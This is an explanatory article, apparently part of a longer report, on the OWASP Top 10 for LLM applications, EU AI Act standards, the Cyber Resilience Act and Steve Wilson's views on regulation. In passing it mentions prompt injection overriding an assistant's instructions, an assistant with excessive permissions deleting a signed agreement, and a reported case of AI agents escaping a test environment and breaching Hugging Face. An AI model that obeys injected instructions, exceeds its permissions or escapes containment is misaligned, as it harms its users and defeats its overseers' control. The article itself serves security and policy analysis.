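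A supplier that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", according to the commentary published with *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. Authorities then assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers, though they can still challenge this with evidence. The presumption applies only to those requirements, so following a cybersecurity standard would not show that a system has adequate human oversight.

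Suppliers don't have to use harmonised standards, but those that don't must show for themselves that their systems comply with the Act. To help do this, a supplier could document how it tested for each of the ten risks on the OWASP list and include the results in its technical file. An authority might find this persuasive but would not have to presume that the system complies.

Following OWASP's list, whatever its quality, creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission did not request the list, no European standards body adopted it, and the Official Journal does not cite it. Following the ETSI specification that grew out of the British code creates no presumption either. ETSI can write harmonised standards, but its documents have this effect under the AI Act only if the Commission cites them for that purpose.

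The list would also be awkward to turn into such a standard. It ranks risks across the whole industry, while a supplier needs requirements that an assessor can test on one product. A recruitment system could handle all ten risks well and still be insecure because of a risk that isn't on the list.

The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties partly because the standards for the Act are late. The recitals in the Council of the European Union's text of the amendment refer to "the delayed preparation of standards". Without the standards, suppliers would have had to meet broadly worded duties with no agreed way to show they had.

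### The OWASP AI Exchange

OWASP contributes to the European standards through the OWASP AI Exchange, not through Wilson's list. Rob van der Veer, chief AI officer at the consultancy Software Improvement Group, founded the Exchange in October 2022 as the "AI security and privacy guide". The Exchange is slightly older than the list and covers the security of AI in general, including systems that don't use language models.

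According to OWASP, van der Veer works on the AI Act standard in CEN and CENELEC, where EU member states elected him co-editor. He also works on two international standards, ISO/IEC 27090 and 27091, and was lead author of an earlier one on the AI system life cycle. An editor has real influence on a standard's text, but the national delegations have to agree to it. It is unclear how much of the final wording will come from the Exchange.

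The two projects produce different things, though they are easy to confuse because both are free, rely on volunteers, and received flagship status from OWASP in the same month. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* describes the Exchange as a general resource on AI security and privacy, which volunteers edit continuously in a public repository. That is closer to what a standards committee needs than a ranking of ten risks. A vendor would be roughly right to say that OWASP is helping to write the EU's AI security standard, but wrong to conclude that following the Top 10 prepares a product for that standard.

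### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, already affects some LLM products. It covers "products with digital elements", which include most software and connected devices sold in the EU, whether or not they contain AI.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours to warn their national response team once they learn that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in a product. A fuller report is due within 72 hours. *The hardest AI security problems...* (Constantin, 2026) gives the maximum penalty as €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. Most of the law's other requirements start on 11 December 2027.

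Constantin points out that the law governs products, not how a customer deploys an agent, so it fits some OWASP risks better than others. Improper output handling fits easily. If a product runs a model's output as code and attackers exploit this, the manufacturer has a specific flaw to report and can release a patch.

Excessive agency often fits these requirements poorly. If the law firm in the earlier example had bought the assistant that deleted its signed agreement, the manufacturer would probably have had nothing to report, because no attacker exploited anything and the dangerous permission came from the firm's own settings. A software update might not help either, since the firm would have to change the account.

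Prompt injection is somewhere in between. An attacker who uses it to steal files through a product has exploited a weakness, and the manufacturer may well have to report it. But every LLM is vulnerable to prompt injection to some degree, so it is hard to tell what counts as a reportable flaw in the product. One manufacturer might report that the model followed a hidden instruction, while another might consider that unavoidable and report only that the product didn't restrict what the assistant could send.

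The Cyber Resilience Act will cover more of the risk of excessive agency from December 2027, when manufacturers must supply products with secure default settings and a limited attack surface. An email assistant that requires full control of a mailbox just to summarise messages could then breach the Act even if no one has attacked it. High-risk AI products that meet the Cyber Resilience Act's cybersecurity requirements can also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, if the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the required level of protection. They would still have to meet the AI Act's requirements on accuracy and human oversight.

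## Wilson on practitioner standards and government regulation

None of these European laws builds on the OWASP list, although Wilson once hoped that regulators would. He has made few public comments on regulation, mostly in interviews about the list. He has no known position on any US AI bill.

### Regulating use instead of design

When the first edition came out in summer 2023, Wilson told Infosecurity Magazine that he wanted it to become a foundation for standards bodies and regulators. He had in mind the EU AI Act, then still a draft, and the self-regulation the US government was encouraging.

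He liked the draft Act because it focused on "how you use the technology, not what technology you use". He also welcomed its omission of "brittle details, such as model sizes and architectures", because LLMs were at an early stage. A rule that names a particular design stops working when engineers change it. For example, a rule for models above a certain size would not cover a smaller model that better training had made just as capable, while a rule for recruitment software applies whatever model the software uses.

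The final Act includes one detail of this kind. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and this classification brings extra duties. The threshold measures computation instead of model size, but it could become outdated just as easily, and the Act lets the Commission change it. Wilson is not known to have commented on the threshold.

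In *Regulating AI*, Eccleshare (2025), head of information security at the betting company bet365, argues for much the same approach as Wilson's. He wants governments to regulate the use of AI, not its development. But AI can do harm before anyone has put it to use. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, describes how AI agents developed by OpenAI escaped their test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A law that covered only finished products might not have applied to this breach.

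GitHub, Hugging Face and others had complained that the EU was thinking mainly of companies that sell access to private models, at the expense of open-source developers. In the 2023 article, John Sotiropoulos agreed that regulation should be "as vendor-agnostic and as open to all types of usage as possible". He also thought governments might soon force AI companies to disclose more, and pointed to a US Army proposal to require a list of the components in an AI system. Wilson was more optimistic that the companies would do so voluntarily.

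### Beyond a list for developers

Before the first edition, Wilson was already finding it hard to separate security from safety. In The Application Security Podcast's *Steve Wilson -- OWASP Top Ten for LLMs*, recorded in mid-2023, he said his volunteers were arguing about what counted as a vulnerability. One of his examples was privacy law. Companies know how to delete a customer's record from a database, but he didn't know how to remove a record from a model trained on it. A company could therefore break privacy rules without an attacker.

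Wilson was surprised by what security staff asked for in early 2024, when the project surveyed people about the second version of its list. Mello's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM 2.0* reports that more than 100 people replied and that data privacy was a leading concern. Respondents also wanted advice on safety and bias. Wilson said these had not been an application-security team's job before, but employers were now asking such teams to help. About three-quarters of the replies came from people new to the project or just becoming active in it, so the survey may not reflect the wider profession. The next edition had no separate entry on bias.

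By late 2024 Wilson described OWASP's Top 10 lists as "mostly lists of problems". In AI or Not's *Steve Wilson and Pamela Isom*, he said that such a list left companies wondering whether LLMs were safe to use, and that a year earlier most security chiefs had banned them. The project had since written a checklist of what a security chief should put in place first and was preparing a guide to defensive products. Wilson didn't mention NIST, MITRE, the EU AI Act or any US bill in that conversation. SC Media's *Inside the OWASP GenAI Security Project*, an October 2025 podcast episode that the project sponsored, covers his reasons for serving people other than developers.

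In *The Developer's Playbook for Large Language Model Security*, Wilson (2024) emphasises the responsibility of people who work on AI, borrowing Spider-Man's motto about power and responsibility. The book draws heavily on the OWASP list but, according to Help Net Security's review, is not an official OWASP product, so its advice is Wilson's own. In an ITSPmagazine podcast about the book, he said that work on some of the risks has to start with product managers, before anyone writes code.

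### What "enforceable controls" means

In a September 2026 press release from OWASP, Wilson called for "enforceable controls around what these systems can access, decide and do".

He meant technical enforcement, not law. If the law firm's email server blocks files sent to unknown addresses, it enforces that rule whatever the assistant tries to do. Telling the assistant not to send the files doesn't enforce the rule, because an instruction hidden in a contract might override it. The same press release announced that the project had received a donated specification, the Agent Control Standard, which extends the project's guidance towards enforcing rules on AI agents while they run. It is an engineering standard and creates no legal duty.

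Wilson's view of the best defence had changed by then. In 2023 he told The Application Security Podcast that the most promising protection against prompt injection was a separate model trained only to screen for it. He compared prompt injection to phishing and already doubted that training could solve it, so he was less confident than his later account to ReversingLabs suggests.

By early 2026 Wilson had given up on screening as a solution. On *Securing Agentic AI*, a podcast from the AI-security company Alice, he called it a "turtles all the way down" problem, since the screening model can fall for the same tricks. He suggested treating agents more like employees. People can also be deceived, so companies monitor them and limit the damage they can do.

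### NIST, MITRE and the law

The Alice interview also contains Wilson's clearest comments on government. "Nobody's going to write a law around the OWASP Top 10," he said, "and should they?" This is less ambitious than his hope in 2023 but doesn't contradict it, because a regulator can build on a document without making it compulsory. A practical reason to avoid such a law is that the list changes. If a law had adopted the 2023 edition, companies would still have had to report on insecure plugin design after OWASP stopped listing it separately.

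Wilson called NIST, MITRE and the US cybersecurity agency CISA "incredible resources". But when he started the list, he expected NIST or MITRE to take a year or two to publish guidance on something so new. He wants government agencies to support programmes that can move faster, and suggested that OWASP's collaboration with NIST and MITRE might be the model. He didn't say what form that support should take.

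When Wilson said in this interview that "regulating it out of existence isn't going to hold water anymore", he was talking about security chiefs who block AI tools on their own networks, not about legislation.

His colleagues have said less about government. In a December 2025 announcement by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025), neither Scott Clinton nor Rock Lambros commented on regulation. Clinton said that security practices "must keep pace" with the adoption of AI, and Lambros explained how securing agents differs from securing single models.

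### Speed, experience and free access

The best argument for practitioner standards is speed. Wilson's group will have published three editions before the AI Act's main high-risk duties apply in December 2027. He told Alice that they planned the first edition as three two-week sprints, though in 2023 he had described an eight-week schedule. He thought a document planned for the following year would have been out of date when it appeared.

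The comparison is a little unfair to lawmakers, who have to consult the people a law will bind and decide what happens to those who break it. Volunteers can publish quickly partly because nobody has to obey them. They have also been late, releasing the second edition in November 2024 when Wilson had hoped for that summer. Governments also don't always need a new law. Dempsey describes a wave of lawsuits and investigations after the AI incidents of 2026, and existing laws are part of the response.

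Another argument is that practitioners know the systems. In an endorsement published by the OWASP AI Exchange, Dimitri van Zantvliet, director of cybersecurity at Dutch Railways, calls for standards "written by those who build and defend these systems every day". This experience is valuable, particularly for practical advice, but it has blind spots. For example, practitioners ranked misinformation much lower than it ranks in the incident record. People whose job is to stop attackers may well pay less attention to harm that can happen without one.

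The list is also free, whereas many formal standards are sold by the copy, so a small company can use it without a compliance budget. It is the same everywhere, while TechTarget's *Developers facing a patchwork of competing AI safety regulations* (2026) describes rules that vary by region. A company that sells in several countries can give all its developers the same list, but it still has to check each country's law.

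### No audit and no penalty

OWASP doesn't check whether companies follow the list and can't punish those that ignore it. Wilson's account of the original web Top 10 shows how much this matters. In 2023 he told The Application Security Podcast that such lists had taught developers what to look for and allowed companies to build tools that find common flaws automatically. But he also said, more than 20 years after the first web list, that "most people's web applications still aren't secure" and that they had dozens or hundreds of known vulnerabilities. He argued that companies could at least manage the problem.

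Customers can make up for some of this by writing the list into contracts, but those contracts mostly protect the customers themselves. For example, a job applicant whose CV leaks from a recruitment assistant has no contract with the assistant's developer.

A voluntary list also puts careful companies at a disadvantage if their competitors skip the work and charge less. In another endorsement of the AI Exchange, Sri Manda, chief security officer of the exercise company Peloton, calls regulation "critical", partly because it creates a level playing field for vendors.

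### Votes and security vendors

The ranking still depends mostly on a vote. In early 2024 Wilson told Mello that the second version would have "a significant new focus on data gathering", but he later told ReversingLabs that 2026 was the first year with enough data to influence the ranking.

The delay was partly due to how public databases record flaws. A program is either open to SQL injection or it isn't, but every LLM is open to prompt injection to some degree, which is hard to capture in a vulnerability record. Wilson's team worked with MITRE and others on a common way to record these risks. The 2026 incident data is an improvement, though the project itself sorted the incidents.

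The vote matters more because many of the people involved in the list sell security products. Wilson worked for one security vendor when he started the list and works for another now. He told Alice that several founders of companies selling "guardrails", which filter what goes into and out of a model, had worked on the first edition. Some have since sold their companies to larger security firms.

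Sponsors have a commercial interest too. The project gained four more sponsors in September 2026, including the network-security company F5. Trend Micro's *Stay Ahead of AI Threats* tells customers that the company's Gold sponsorship shows a commitment to "not just following industry standards but actively shaping them". The same page says that a list is not enough and offers Trend Micro's product as the next step. This marketing doesn't show that Trend Micro changed any entry, but it does show that the company advertises its sponsorship as a way to influence standards.

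Wilson says sponsors give the project time and resources to do more, including events. OWASP has a general policy of not endorsing commercial products, which stops the project from recommending a sponsor's firewall. But a sponsor could benefit just as much if the risk its firewall addresses moved up the list.

Outside review is a better safeguard. The project's separate list on AI agents had a review board that included representatives of NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. A similar board for the LLM list would help, as would publishing how the vote split between vendors and everyone else.

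The incident data is also a check on vendors, but it doesn't settle the most important case, prompt injection. Prompt injection ranks first because of the vote, and many AI-security companies sell products to stop it. This doesn't prove bias, since there are good technical reasons for the ranking.

Wilson now says that the guardrails some of his contributors sold are not enough, so his advice doesn't simply follow their interests. But he also recommends that companies monitor agents the way they monitor employees, and his employer, Exabeam, is developing a product category to do that. He may well be right, but buyers should know about the connection.

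### Whether the two approaches compete

Laws and practitioner lists mostly serve different purposes. A law can give the job applicant rights and fine a company that ignores them, while the list can help that company's developers keep the CV from leaking. Mo Sadek, who interviewed Wilson for Alice, described a similar division between OWASP and the slower agencies. In his view, NIST provides a well-structured framework and OWASP can show people how to put it into practice.

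Practitioner standards and government regulation would compete if companies used the OWASP Top 10 as an argument against legislation. An industry group could tell lawmakers that its members already follow the list and need no further rules. Wilson hasn't made that argument in his known statements, but in 2023 he hoped the list would support self-regulation as well as law, and others could use that hope to support the argument. Lawmakers should then ask who checks that the members follow the list, and what happens to those that don't.
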